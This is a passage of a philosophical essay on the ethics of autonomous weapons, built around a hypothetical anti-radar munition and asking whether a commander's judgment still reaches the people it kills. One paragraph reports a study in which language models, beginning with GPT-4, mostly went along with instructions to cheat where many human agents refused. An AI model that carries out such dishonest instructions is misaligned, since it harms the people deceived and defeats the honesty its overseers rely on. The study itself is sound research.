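But the missile comparison leaves out that somebody normally picks the coordinates because of what is there. Analysts have studied a building, concluded that it is a headquarters and perhaps checked whether there is a school next door. The officer doesn't know the names of the people inside, but the judgment behind the launch concerns a particular place. In the radar mission, nobody had examined the spot beside the farm track where the radar was standing. The missile case shows that a commander may kill people without knowing who they are, but not that a commander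 may do so without knowing where they are or who is standing next to them.

Mines are closer to the radar mission in this respect, since a soldier who lays one cannot know what else will be happening when someone steps on it. They are also a much less reassuring comparison. Sparrow concedes that people are uneasy about anonymous long-range killing, and perhaps especially about landmines, so the analogy might only make them more uncomfortable with existing weapons. He concludes that it would be unfair to reject autonomous weapons on these grounds as long as the ethics of war has not decisively ruled out the existing ones.

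The objection to mines, though, probably rests on whom they are likely to kill rather than on the indeterminacy of their targets. An ordinary antipersonnel mine responds to weight, so a farmer can set it off as well as a soldier, and it may stay active long after the war. In his later rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow observes that armies can also use such mines to defend a fixed installation, in marked areas fenced to keep civilians out. Hardly anyone except an attacker will then cut through the fence, and an attacker should expect mines behind it. Nobody can say in advance who will set off a fenced mine or one on a village path, yet the fenced mine is far easier to defend, so indeterminacy can't explain the difference.

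The landmine example of Purves and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their objection applies to a mine that picks out combatants but not to an ordinary one, although the victims of both are equally undetermined when soldiers lay the mines. They must therefore object to the weapon's choosing rather than to the indeterminacy of its victims. The discriminating mine is less objectionable by Nagel's standard, because it kills people for being combatants, a fact about them that can justify an attack, whereas the ordinary mine kills them merely for being there.

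### Whether a means can be an insult

Jenkins and Purves took Sparrow's comparisons further than he wanted to go, calling the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They added that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and autonomous weapons could be expected to kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons would be consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. They did not see indeterminacy as a new problem either. In a note, they suggested that indeterminacy prompts the worry that nobody is responsible for what these weapons do, a worry they had answered elsewhere.

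Skerker and colleagues argue that a weapon that avoided civilian casualties altogether could not violate Nagel's ban on attacking an enemy through the lives of its civilians. This addresses only half of what Nagel says, because he also limits what armies may do to combatants. He thinks flamethrowers and napalm are atrocities whoever the target is, because they "attack the men, not the soldiers". On this view, a weapon that spared every civilian could still be a wrong way to kill soldiers.

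Sparrow's answer relies on this second kind of limit. He argues that even if an autonomous weapon is only a means by which a commander kills, a means can itself express disrespect. His example is the mutilation of corpses, which people regard as a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes the dead no suffering. Conventions about what counts as mutilation change, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than any of them. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and he cites a survey that found strong hostility to allowing robots to kill.

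Defenders reply that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow answers that if defenders claim the robot is the means by which an officer kills, they must accept that it is the officer's weapon, not merely a platform that carries one. People can then object to the robot as a means of killing without objecting to the missile.

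Skerker and colleagues remain unconvinced. They say that weapons such as poison gas and napalm are "evil in themselves" because they cause gratuitous suffering, and that autonomous weapons don't. Sparrow partly answers this in his rejoinder, where he says the argument from suffering looks weaker once we honestly consider what accepted weapons do to people. In his first article, he mentions soldiers who die of burns, or bleed to death in the mud, without anyone having broken the rules.

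The example of mutilated corpses shows that suffering isn't the only thing that matters. But a soldier who cuts up a corpse usually means to degrade the enemy, or at least knows that everyone will see it that way. A commander who sends a munition after a radar to protect pilots need not mean to degrade anyone, so the insult has to come entirely from what the public thinks the use of robots expresses. Sparrow accepts that this part of his case rests on convention. A survey is weak evidence even for the convention, since people may oppose killer robots because they expect them to malfunction. Skerker and colleagues also want such data examined critically before anyone treats them as decisive.

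Sparrow's objection to the means is compatible with the transmission claim, since it holds that the commander's attitude does reach the radar crew and is disrespectful. Someone could believe that the munition carries the commander's judgment perfectly and still think it a degrading way to kill people. The objection also doesn't depend on distance, because a robot sent into the next room would be just as degrading.

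### Whether remoteness weakens the judgment

Skerker and colleagues grant that long-range killing makes it easier not to feel the value of the lives one takes, but they defend a missile officer on a submarine who never sees what his missile does. They argue that he still makes the targeting decision and can "intellectually grapple with the weight of his actions". He needs to understand that his victims' lives matter to them as his does to him, but he doesn't need to know their biographies. Part of the weight comes from knowing that an enemy could attack him and his fellow citizens too.

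Skerker and colleagues mean this as a contrast with the autonomous weapon, which cannot grapple with anything. But the commander of the radar mission can think about the crews just as the submarine officer thinks about his victims. Skerker and colleagues could object that the commander isn't the one targeting the crews. That would repeat their rights-ceding argument, which doesn't depend on how far away the commander is.

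People may not grapple with a decision even when they can, and psychologists have tried to measure whether remoteness makes killing easier. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues at California State University, Northridge, built a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds but left them alive. They chose ladybirds because people like them. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) says they recruited more than 330 students, while Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports 317 participants. Each student received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and had to send at least two along a conveyor belt into the grinder.

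Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from elsewhere, watching and listening over a video link. Some of the remote students believed the machine was fairly near, and the rest believed it was on the other side of the country. The remote students killed more ladybirds than those in the same room. Their beliefs about the distance made little difference, and the researchers concluded that the effect was "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance". Students who killed more also reported fewer negative feelings about it.

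The experiment was very unlike war, since the students had no enemy, no orders and no good reason to kill more than two insects. The number they killed also does not show how well they judged. Those beside the machine may simply have been squeamish, and squeamishness can make soldiers judge worse, for instance by making them hesitate to fire at someone about to kill a comrade.

Every remote student watched the machine at work, so the comparison is also closer to a soldier on the spot versus a drone pilot than to a drone pilot versus the radar mission. Killing might be even easier with no picture at all, but the experiment did not test that. The results suggest that most of the effect comes from leaving the room. If so, the effect already applies to artillery crews, bomber crews and the submarine officer, and a few hundred extra kilometres will add little.

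There is similar evidence about helping people. The people near us are usually also the ones we know most about and can most easily help, so it is hard to tell which of these factors makes us feel obliged to help them. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, the psychologists Nagel and Waldmann separated these factors in five experiments and found that distance itself did not change how strongly people felt obliged to help. The experiments were about helping strangers, but if the same pattern holds for killing enemies, a commander's judgment will suffer more from knowing little about the people in the cabin than from being far from them.

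### Rules, examples and goals

A better test of the worry about autonomous weapons would measure how people behave when they delegate an act to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) did this with cheating in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned money based on the numbers reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so inflated reports earned them more than true ones. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

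| How the participant acted | What this involved | Share who were honest | A similar order to a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in person | Stating the result of each roll | About 95% | None |
| Gave rules | Choosing the number to report for each of the six results | About 75% | Attack any transmitter that matches this profile |
| Chose training examples | Picking an honest, partly dishonest or wholly dishonest set of past reports | About 50% | Attack as in these past missions |
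| Set a goal | Turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | Protect the aircraft and keep harm to civilians proportionate |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in almost the same way. Köbis and colleagues had expected examples and goals to encourage cheating, because these let people profit from a lie without spelling it out, but were surprised by how many people cheated when they had to write the rules themselves.

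The participants' lies earned them a few cents, put no careers at risk and killed no one. A commander may have to explain a vague order to superiors or a court, which makes it harder to use the order to avoid blame. The participants also knew that false reports were dishonest, whereas most decisions about military risk have no answer as obvious as the number on a die. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often commanders would accept too much danger to civilians.

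The pattern is still worrying, more so for some weapons than others. The commander of the radar mission gives something like a rule and has to state what the munition will attack, where, and until when. A commander who tells the planning munition to protect the aircraft and keep harm proportionate is closer to the person turning the dial. This commander can get a more ruthless mission without having to consider how many farm workers it is acceptable to kill for one radar.

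The drop from 95 to 75 percent suggests that even exact instructions don't fully prevent cheating. But people who wrote rules for the machine also decided beforehand what to report for every possible result, while people who reported in person dealt with each roll as it came. Some of the extra cheating may have come from deciding in the abstract rather than from using a machine. The commander also decides in the abstract, so the finding is relevant either way.

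In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans, which counts against the idea that delegating to a machine is enough to make people careless. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while the language models tested, beginning with GPT-4, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

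Soldiers who disobey risk much more than a small bonus, so fewer of them may refuse. Even so, the result supports Leveringhaus's concern about losing people who can say no. It has mixed implications for the transmission claim. A machine that always complies will carry a commander's good judgment to the target more faithfully than a subordinate who may disobey, but it will also faithfully carry out an order that a decent subordinate would have refused.

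Physical distance is not a separate problem from not knowing who an autonomous weapon's targets are. Suppose a soldier crouching beside a high wall releases a small munition to search the courtyard on the other side and kill anyone carrying a rifle. The courtyard is ten metres away, but the soldier doesn't know who is in it, whom the munition will find first, or whether a child is standing next to that person. A drone pilot 8,000 kilometres away who has watched the same courtyard all morning may know all of this. If the soldier's judgment is worse than the pilot's, that is because the soldier hasn't seen who is in the courtyard.

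## Delay between the decision and the strike

A drone pilot who has watched a courtyard all morning knows who is in it at noon, but not who will be there seventy minutes later. The commander of the radar mission activates the munition at noon, and the crew die seventy minutes later. During that time, the commander may fall asleep or come to regret the order without changing what the munition does. Anyone who claims that the crew's deaths were based on the commander's judgment has to explain how that judgment can last that long when the commander does nothing to maintain it.

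### Intentions for now and for later

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future, such as intending to finish an article by the end of the month, from the intention with which someone is acting now, such as typing in order to write the article's first sentence. A soldier who decides on Monday to blow up a bridge on Friday has the first kind of intention all week, and has the second kind as well when setting off the explosives on Friday.

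In the radar mission, nobody has an intention in acting at the moment of the strike. The commander had one at noon, when giving the order, but the intended result was still in the future, and the commander had nothing left to do after giving the order.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman explains why people form intentions in advance instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One reason is that thinking takes time, and they may not have much when they need to act. Another is that people have to coordinate with one another and with their own other plans. For example, because Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, his spouse can arrange to meet him, and he only has to work out how to get to the airport after seeing a friend that afternoon.

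Plans are useful in this way only if people rarely reconsider them. Bratman therefore takes an intention to be a commitment that resists reconsideration, even despite some new information, but can still be revoked. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby, which they would prefer if they thought about it. Reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, and if those drawbacks outweigh the benefit of a slightly better evening, it is reasonable to carry on to the theatre. So people can reasonably act on a plan that they would reasonably have dropped if they had reconsidered it. Davidson had compared an intention for the future to an "interim report" on what now seems best, and Bratman thinks this makes plans sound too tentative.

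Bratman's account supports the transmission claim up to a point. A commander who doesn't reconsider the order at half past twelve still stands by it, just as Bratman, while asleep, still intends to fly home. Reconsidering would also disrupt aircrews, who are planning their route on the assumption that the munition is searching for radars. But Bratman justifies sticking to a plan by weighing the trouble of reconsidering it against the possible benefit. A few minutes of a commander's time matter very little compared with the lives of a radar crew and anyone near them, so Bratman's reasoning will often require the commander to reconsider the strike.

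Bratman adds that people seldom deliberate about *whether* to reconsider. They rely on habits that lead them to notice some changes and overlook others. The mission parameters are a crude substitute for such habits. The munition will not attack if the radar is too near the village or if it is past two o'clock. But the commander had to choose these conditions at noon, and no other change will keep the munition from attacking, however obvious it would be to a person on the spot.

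### Whether the judgment is still the commander's

Bratman describes people who could change their minds and act accordingly, whereas the commander in the basic radar mission can't act on a change of mind.

In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero (2006) imagines a philosopher who decides today to spill some ink during tomorrow's lecture. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment and knock over the inkpot. She could hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink, which would give her a powerful new reason to do it. Or she could simply decide, and spill the ink tomorrow because she still finds it worth doing. Ferrero counts only the last as a genuine decision about the future, because it is the only case in which she acts freely on the original merits of the idea. He borrows the philosopher David Velleman's remark that a decision is not like lighting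 a fuse. If the lecturer took the pill and changed her mind overnight, the ink would still spill.

Activating the munition is like lighting a fuse, because the commander does something at noon that kills someone at ten past one. This differs from Bratman's deciding on Friday to fly on Sunday, which is a decision about a later action.

The delay doesn't refute the transmission claim, since a fuse can carry out a judgment. A demolition engineer who checks that a site is empty and lights a ten-minute fuse brings the chimney down based on the judgment that it is safe. A fuse is more dependable than a person's resolution. Ferrero recalls Sartre's gambler, who has sworn never to gamble again but finds at the table that his resolution is only a memory and nothing prevents him from playing. A munition can't waver in this way, but it carries out the commander's original judgment regardless of what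 the commander thinks afterwards.

If the commander still approves of the attack at ten past one, it is clear whose judgment the munition carries out. It matters little if the commander is asleep by then, because people keep their opinions while they sleep. But suppose the commander decides at half past twelve that the attack was a mistake. The crew then die on the basis of a judgment that perhaps nobody still holds. A defender can still say that human judgment reached them, but would have to add that it was out of date.

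People sometimes want a judgment they made earlier to be followed later. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draws on advance care directives, in which people write down what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Doctors who follow such a document years later are carrying out the patient's judgment. Devitt proposes similar "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, in which commanders and experts would decide beforehand, without time pressure, what a system may do. They would first work with the system in simulations that slow down very fast systems and speed up very slow ones so that people can follow them.

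This could well improve the judgment that people make at the start, but the medical comparison makes the weapon look slightly better than it should. A care directive concerns the signer's own treatment, and a doctor at the bedside can see whether the patient is in the condition it describes. The radar crew have not agreed to be attacked, and no one is at the cabin to check whether the situation is as expected.

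### The last moment for thinking again

MacIntosh reports an objection by the American lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell. On his account, the moment before a weapon kills is the last chance to reconsider, and if no human decides then, people have arguably abdicated their responsibility for the death. He compares that moment to the final telephone call to a governor who can still stop an execution.

In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell holds that a human being must make the ultimate decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". She is replying to two other lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher, who argue that people are always part of the decision to kill because they build and program the weapons. Their argument is close to the claim that human judgment can be transmitted through a weapon to its targets. O'Connell answers that Schmitt and Thurnher admit the human contribution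 may come long before the death but do not address what follows from this. She thinks most people would agree that no meaningful human involvement remains when someone programmed the computer months or years before an operation.

O'Connell has two main reasons for requiring a person to decide close to the time of the strike. Killing is lawful only when it is necessary, and someone has to believe in good faith that it is. Deciding to kill is also an act of moral judgment, even for someone with a legal right to do it, and in rare cases conscience may require a person to defy the law. Both reasons concern the person who decides, and neither immediately explains why the decision must come late, since a commander can also exercise conscience well before the strike. To explain the timing, O'Connell must add that the killing may no longer be necessary by the time of the strike, or that a person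 may feel the pull of conscience only when a death is close.

Her rule is more flexible than the one MacIntosh reports. She suggests that the permissible delay might depend on the target, and that defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, could be more automatic. But she would also apply the rule to existing weapons. Nobody can call off an intercontinental ballistic missile during the many minutes between launch and impact, and she thinks states might have to refit such missiles to make that possible. A delay of "months or years" is an easy case, but she gives no figure that would settle whether seventy minutes is too long.

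A later essay, O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, endorses stricter conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. People must be fully aware of the situation in each attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have time to think about what the attack means, and be able to suspend or abort it. The radar mission fails the first, second and fourth conditions, and O'Connell acknowledges that the conditions amount to a ban.

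A person who decides at the last moment has two advantages over one who decided earlier. They may know more, and they may respond differently to what they already knew. A governor who can still stop an execution by telephone might hear of new evidence, or might feel unable to let the prisoner die.

### The chance to refrain

MacIntosh takes the second possibility from Nussbaum's *Equity and Mercy* (1993). As he presents her view, acting on a decision can also teach a person about right and wrong. For example, someone plans to kill a man because he believes justice requires it, then finds that he can't go through with it and concludes that justice requires something else, perhaps mercy. He now thinks any death is more horrible than he used to believe, though he expects no more deaths than before. If a machine does the killing and nobody can recall it, he will not get this chance to learn.

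Mercy usually means punishing people less than they deserve, and Ransome notes that this seems to conflict with justice. Sparing the radar crew would not conflict with justice, because nobody is punishing them and, like Nagel's conscript, they may have done nothing wrong. However, sparing them might get a pilot killed.

Soldiers sometimes spare enemies at the last moment. Renic's *Battlefield Mercy* describes how Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, crept within range of an Austrian officer and was about to fire when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too. He let the officer live, though he knew it was his duty to shoot. The German writer Ernst Jünger spared a panicking French soldier who held up a photograph of himself with his family. In the Gulf War, British helicopter crews circled over Iraqi tanks before destroying them, to warn the men inside and give them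 a chance to get out.

Renic considers such mercy good but not obligatory, and only when the enemy poses no immediate physical threat. When the danger is imminent and serious, he considers it unjust to hold back. The radar crew are a borderline case because they can't hurt the commander but are there to help shoot down pilots who will soon be overhead. A helicopter that circled over a working air-defence radar to warn its crew might itself be shot down.

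The British pilots wanted to destroy the tanks and had no need to kill the crews, a distinction that the other two stories don't bring out. The army in the radar mission also needs only to destroy the radar, and the deaths of three people do not help the aircraft if the radar is wrecked anyway. A person at the scene who controlled the situation might find a way to destroy the equipment without killing the people, but the munition can only dive or not dive.

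Leveringhaus worries most about the loss of mercy. He accepts that enemy soldiers have no right to it, but argues that rights are not always all that matters morally. He notes that even the crew of a high-altitude bomber have to decide whether to press the button, and he leaves it to those who favour autonomous weapons to show that the lives saved make up for removing that decision. *Bez prawa do litości* ("Without the right to mercy", 2020) gives the argument similar weight. It reviews four arguments that autonomous weapons violate human dignity and finds that only the one from the absence of mercy is both valid and distinct from other kinds of objection, but that it doesn't justify a worldwide ban.

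Mercy is separate from the transmission of judgment. The commander may have judged correctly at noon that killing the crew of a working radar was justified, and the munition may have transmitted that judgment intact to the cabin. Lussu, too, could have judged correctly that he was entitled to fire, but he then also decided whether to shoot that particular man. Nobody makes that second decision about the radar crew. This is a real loss, but it doesn't show that their deaths lacked a justification in somebody's mind.

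### MacIntosh's reasons for not reconsidering

MacIntosh denies that people should always leave themselves a last chance to reconsider, even though doing so seems to have little downside and might prevent a mistake. He lists cases in which a conscientious person, acting on the best information available and aiming at the best expected outcome, would do better to activate the weapon and let it finish. One way to test these cases is to imagine a munition with a data link that lets the commander recall it until it begins its dive.

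Citing Bratman, MacIntosh describes some cases in which people see most clearly what they ought to do while they are planning. Because they expect confusion or temptation later, they decide in advance and stick to the decision. Heller (2023) supports this with decades of psychological research, arguing that bias, negative emotion and physical limits profoundly distort human decisions, especially in danger. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Their motto is a line from Dostoevsky about the desire for independent choice.

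Heller's evidence bears more on a frightened soldier than on this commander, who is in the same room at noon and at ten past one and is not under fire at either time. It is also a reason not to idealise mission planners, who have biases of their own. Noon is a good time to decide how much danger to farm workers would be justified to destroy one radar, because nobody is yet caught up in a particular attack, but it is too early to tell reliably whether farm workers will be next to the cabin when the weapon strikes. A commander could set the standard at noon and check the scene before the strike. MacIntosh's planning cases therefore support deciding early what would justify an attack, but they give no reason to avoid checking later whether the facts fit.

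MacIntosh next considers actions whose immediate horror may hide a greater long-term benefit. His example is the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, on the traditional view that it saved more lives than it took. If that view were right, he says, nobody should have radioed the aircraft to call off the mission. MacIntosh knows that historians dispute this view, and Nagel would reject the example however many lives the bombs saved. In the radar mission, the commander might similarly be tempted to spare three people now and so let more pilots die that afternoon.

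But someone who reconsiders can take the pilots into account again. The example shows that the commander should reach the same answer the second time, but it doesn't show that the commander shouldn't reconsider. If headquarters cancels the flights at half past twelve, the long-term benefit disappears, and only someone who reconsiders will notice.

In another kind of case, a threat may work only if the enemy believes that nobody will go back on it. MacIntosh thinks it can be rational to commit to such a threat and carry it out if it fails, even though doing so would then do no good. This idea is disputed in the theory of rational choice. He suggests that people who adopt the strategy come to care about following it. A machine that nobody can recall makes the threat even more convincing, and MacIntosh mentions the "doomsday machine", which retaliates automatically whatever its makers later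 want. Bratman is more cautious about sticking to a plan for its own sake. He restricts his theory of plans to avoid an analogue of "rule-worship", the charge that some moralists follow a good rule even when breaking it would plainly be better.

None of this applies to the radar mission as it stands, because the army has told the enemy nothing. Suppose it instead announces that from noon it will destroy any radar that transmits in the area, and that nobody will be able to call the munition off. Most crews switch off, and aircraft pass without anyone dying. One crew keeps transmitting, and the munition kills them. If killing them would have been justified anyway, the announcement changes little. If it would not have been, perhaps because the last aircraft had already passed, then the commander has judged that *threatening* to kill them was justified, which can't replace a judgment that killing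 them was. MacIntosh himself recalls the philosopher Gregory Kavka's paradox that it may be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do.

MacIntosh's last relevant group is weapons that nobody could recall. No one can stop a bullet just before it hits and reconsider, so a strict requirement to reconsider at the point of lethal effect would rule out every gun. He adds that some weapons could have a radio link but are safer without one, because an enemy might break into it and use the weapon for evil ends. This describes the basic radar mission fairly well. The risk of a break-in is a good reason to accept a munition that people can't redirect, but a weaker reason to reject a receiver that could only call off the attack, because an enemy who broke into that receiver could save the radar but couldn't use the munition to attack anyone.

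The example of the bullet refutes the objection as MacIntosh reports it, but not O'Connell's own version, because a soldier who pulls the trigger decides very near the time of impact. MacIntosh replies that a weapon that strikes seconds after the decision differs only in degree from one that strikes hours, days or years later. He is right, but differences in degree can be large enough to matter. Looking away from a toddler in the bath for ten minutes differs only in degree from looking away for one second, but it is far more dangerous.

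### A change of heart and a change of facts

MacIntosh thinks that if the commander knew at noon that compassion would set in later, and activated the munition anyway, the compassion is no reason to recall it, because the commander has already taken it into account. Learning that many more people will die than expected is a reason to reconsider, and MacIntosh agrees that it can be obligatory to stay alert to such news. If nobody can recall the weapon but a warning can reach the target first, he thinks people might even have to send one.

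Suppose that at half past twelve the commander feels sick at the thought of the crew's families. At a quarter to one, a report arrives that a school party has stopped for a picnic in one of the fields. By MacIntosh's standard, the commander should endure the feeling and act on the report, but without a data link neither can affect the munition. MacIntosh uses this distinction between feelings and new facts to defend weapons that nobody can recall. It also limits their use, because such weapons are less safe when the facts are more likely to change before the strike. The legal duty to cancel certain attacks also depends on what attackers find out, not on how they feel.

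Nussbaum's example doesn't clearly fit either side, because the man who can't go through with the killing has learned no new fact about his victim but may have learned something about killing. MacIntosh replies that many acts teach people nothing of this kind, for instance because they already know the horror of killing, and that the mere possibility of a moral discovery can't be a reason to wait, or nobody could ever act. MacIntosh adds that people can also learn afterwards, by studying film of the attack or talking to witnesses and relatives.

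The first answer is reasonable for an experienced commander, but less reasonable for one who has never seen what the munition does to a cabin. The second leaves out the crew killed in the strike. If the commander watches the film that evening and resolves never to order such an attack again, only future crews will benefit.

It is also hard to discount a feeling properly before having it. Lussu presumably knew that Austrian officers smoked, and Jünger knew that French soldiers had families. If either man had foreseen his reaction, MacIntosh's rule would have required him to fire. Some people will think this shows a flaw in the rule, and others that an officer who indulges his feelings at the front risks his own men's lives. Both groups can agree that the commander should not recall the munition merely because the order has become unpleasant to think about.

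### How fast a judgment goes out of date

The longer the delay, the more likely it is that the facts behind the decision have changed. Suppose a commander has an accurate picture of a radar site at noon and judges that an attack would be justified. If changes that would make the attack unjustified, such as the arrival of a group of farm workers, happen on average once every two hours, the chance that none has happened after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/2), where e is about 2.718. That chance is 88 percent at 12:15, 56 percent at 1:10, 37 percent at 2:00 and 5 percent at 6:00.

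| Delay | One relevant change every 20 hours | Every 2 hours | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 88% | 47% |
| 70 minutes | 94% | 56% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 37% | under 1% |
| 6 hours | 74% | 5% | under 1% |

How much a delay weakens the original judgment depends on how quickly conditions in the target area change. A six-hour-old judgment about a quiet area can be more reliable than a fifteen-minute-old judgment about a busy one. A one-hour limit on delays would therefore be too strict for some stretches of open sea and far too lax for a market square.

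The formula assumes that changes occur at random, independently and at a steady average rate, but real changes often follow a schedule. If farm workers eat lunch beside the cabin every day at one o'clock, the chance that the site is empty falls sharply at that time, and a commander who knows this can arrange for the search to end earlier.

The calculation also assumes that changes are permanent, but farm workers leave again. If they arrive on average once every two hours when the site is clear, and stay for half an hour on average, the chance that the site is clear stays at or above 80 percent however long the munition waits. A ceasefire, by contrast, removes the original justification for good unless the fighting resumes. If the munition will search for a long time, commanders should worry more about a small chance of a lasting change than about the same chance of a temporary one.

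The commander of the radar mission never had a picture of any site. The judgment at noon covered the whole area for the full two hours and allowed for some ordinary movement, so a tractor crossing a field would not invalidate it. A column of refugees or the cancellation of the flights would, but such events may occur much less often than once in two hours. A broad judgment therefore stays valid longer than a precise one because it is less specific. Nobody had looked at the track where the radar was parked and concluded that it was safe to attack there, so there was no conclusion about that site to become outdated.

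### Guns that fire when the owner is out

O'Connell counts spring guns among the oldest autonomous weapons. Landowners rigged these firearms to a wire so that an intruder would set them off. In 1820 an English court ruled that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after setting one off. The ruling caused such an outcry that seven years later Parliament made it an offence to set spring guns with intent to cause grievous injury, except to protect a house between sunset and sunrise.

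Burke (1974) wrote the unanimous opinion of the Supreme Court of California in *People v. Ceballos*. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo. Somebody had stolen tools from his home, and in May 1970 he found the garage lock bent. The next day he mounted a loaded pistol inside, aimed it at the doors and wired it to fire when one of them opened. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged fifteen and sixteen came to the garage. The elder forced the lock with a crowbar, pulled the door open and was shot in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

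Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot Stephen if he had been there, and that he was entitled to do indirectly what he could have done directly. Several American courts had accepted a similar principle. It resembles the transmission claim in that the owner's justification is supposed to pass through the device to whoever opens the door.

The court rejected the principle for criminal cases. It reasoned that someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers. It also objected that the principle makes guilt depend on "fortuitous results". If two people set identical traps with identical thoughts, one would be innocent because a murderer opened the door and the other guilty because a child did. Ceballos would have lost even under his own principle, because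 the boys were the only people on the premises and the burglary threatened nobody's life.

Part of this reasoning does not apply to war. A householder may not kill a thief just to save some tools, but soldiers may attack enemy soldiers who are not currently threatening them. Burke's worry about firefighters also applies less to the munition, because a wire responds to anyone who opens the door, while the munition responds to the pulses of an air-defence radar, which few civilians emit.

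The point about luck does apply here. If the commander activates the munition without considering who else might be in the area, and it happens to find a radar with nobody nearby, the commander was lucky, like a man whose trap happens to catch a murderer. Whether the commander was entitled to activate it depends on what the commander had good reason to believe at noon. Defenders of the transmission claim should welcome this, because they also think that the judgment matters and not only the result.

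Ceballos told the police that he wanted to protect what little he had, and told the court that he did not want to come home some night and find a desperate thief inside. The second reason concerns a danger to life, but the pistol went off in the afternoon, when Ceballos was away and in no danger. Even if his fear had justified shooting a violent intruder at night, it didn't justify this shot, and the wire worked the same way by day and by night. The English exception allowed such guns only at night, when the owner's reason for setting one was likely to hold, presumably because someone who breaks into a house after dark is more likely to find people there and less likely to be a child who has wandered in.

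### Mines after the peace

Leveringhaus finds autonomous weapons unnervingly similar to the landmines and unexploded shells that remain after a war. He fears that an autonomous weapon might stay far readier for combat than an old mine does, and he asks how anyone could regain control of an autonomous submarine somewhere on the high seas once the fighting was over.

MacIntosh thinks the mistake with landmines is laying them without any plan to deactivate them, when everyone can foresee that they will have to stop working by the end of the war at the latest. He does not think they are wrong because no human acts at the final step. He would accept mines that decayed into something harmless, or that an army could switch off and collect, provided they were almost certain to harm only the enemy in the meantime.

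This seems right, and it fits the transmission claim better than MacIntosh needs it to. A soldier who lays a mine across a path may judge that it is justified to kill enemy troops who attack along it during the war. If an enemy patrol sets it off the next night, they die on the basis of that judgment. If the mine instead lies untouched until nine years after the peace, when a former member of the patrol steps on it, he is still the man the soldier had in mind, but the soldier's judgment no longer covers him, even though nothing the mine could detect has changed.

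The radar munition is supposed to disarm itself at two o'clock on the day of the launch. If it fails to, and a farmer's plough sets it off in the spring, the commander's order will be one cause of the farmer's death, but the commander's judgment covered only the period up to two o'clock.

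## Facts that arise after launch and that no one foresaw

The commander's judgment at noon rests on that morning's reports about the farmland and on expectations about the next two hours. One of those expectations may prove wrong before the munition dives. Whether this breaks the connection between the judgment and the strike depends on what people had considered beforehand.

### A silent radar, an ambulance and an airliner

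Suppose the crew switch their radar off at five past one. Radar crews often do this to avoid attack, so the mission's planners foresaw it. The munition attacks only a source that is transmitting, so it keeps circling and the crew live. The commander had decided at noon to leave silent radars alone, and the munition carries out that decision even though nobody knew when or where a crew would switch off.

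People can foresee an event without thinking it through. If the crew stop transmitting when the munition is already diving, it will either climb away or continue to the last position it measured, depending on its design. A munition that continues will hit the cabin whether the crew went silent to hide or because they had just heard about a ceasefire. A commander who knows about this feature and approves of it has judged that people who were transmitting a few seconds ago are still legitimate targets. Without that knowledge, the commander has made no such judgment, just as a commander unaware of the threshold has not decided how many wrong attacks to accept.

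Suppose the crew keep transmitting, and an ambulance carrying a patient stops beside the cabin to change a wheel. Ambulances use farm roads in wartime, so the planners could have foreseen this, but they wrote nothing about it into the mission parameters. The munition still dives, because it measures only radio pulses and could not have applied a condition about ambulances even if the planners had written one.

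The commander may have considered ambulances and concluded that destroying a radar is justified even if an ambulance is beside it. That would usually be a terrible conclusion, but it would be a judgment about a case like this one, and the munition would carry it out. More probably, if the commander thought about ambulances at all, it was that one would hardly ever stop next to a radar. That is a reason to think the launch justified, but it doesn't imply that the strike is justified when an ambulance is there. The same commander, looking at the farm track, would call the strike off.

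A town council makes a similar judgment when it sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour instead of 30, knowing that a few more people will die on its roads. That judgment may be right, but it doesn't permit drivers to hit a particular boy who runs out after his ball. A driver who sees him must still brake. The basic radar mission has nobody who can make this further judgment, as the driver can.

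Finally, suppose that a civilian airliner has lost its navigation instruments in thick cloud. Its pilots call for help, and at five past one the radar crew are using their radar to guide it to a runway. The radar's pulses have not changed. If the munition destroys the radar, 150 passengers may die. Nobody on the commander's staff had imagined anything like this, and it would be unfair to expect them to.

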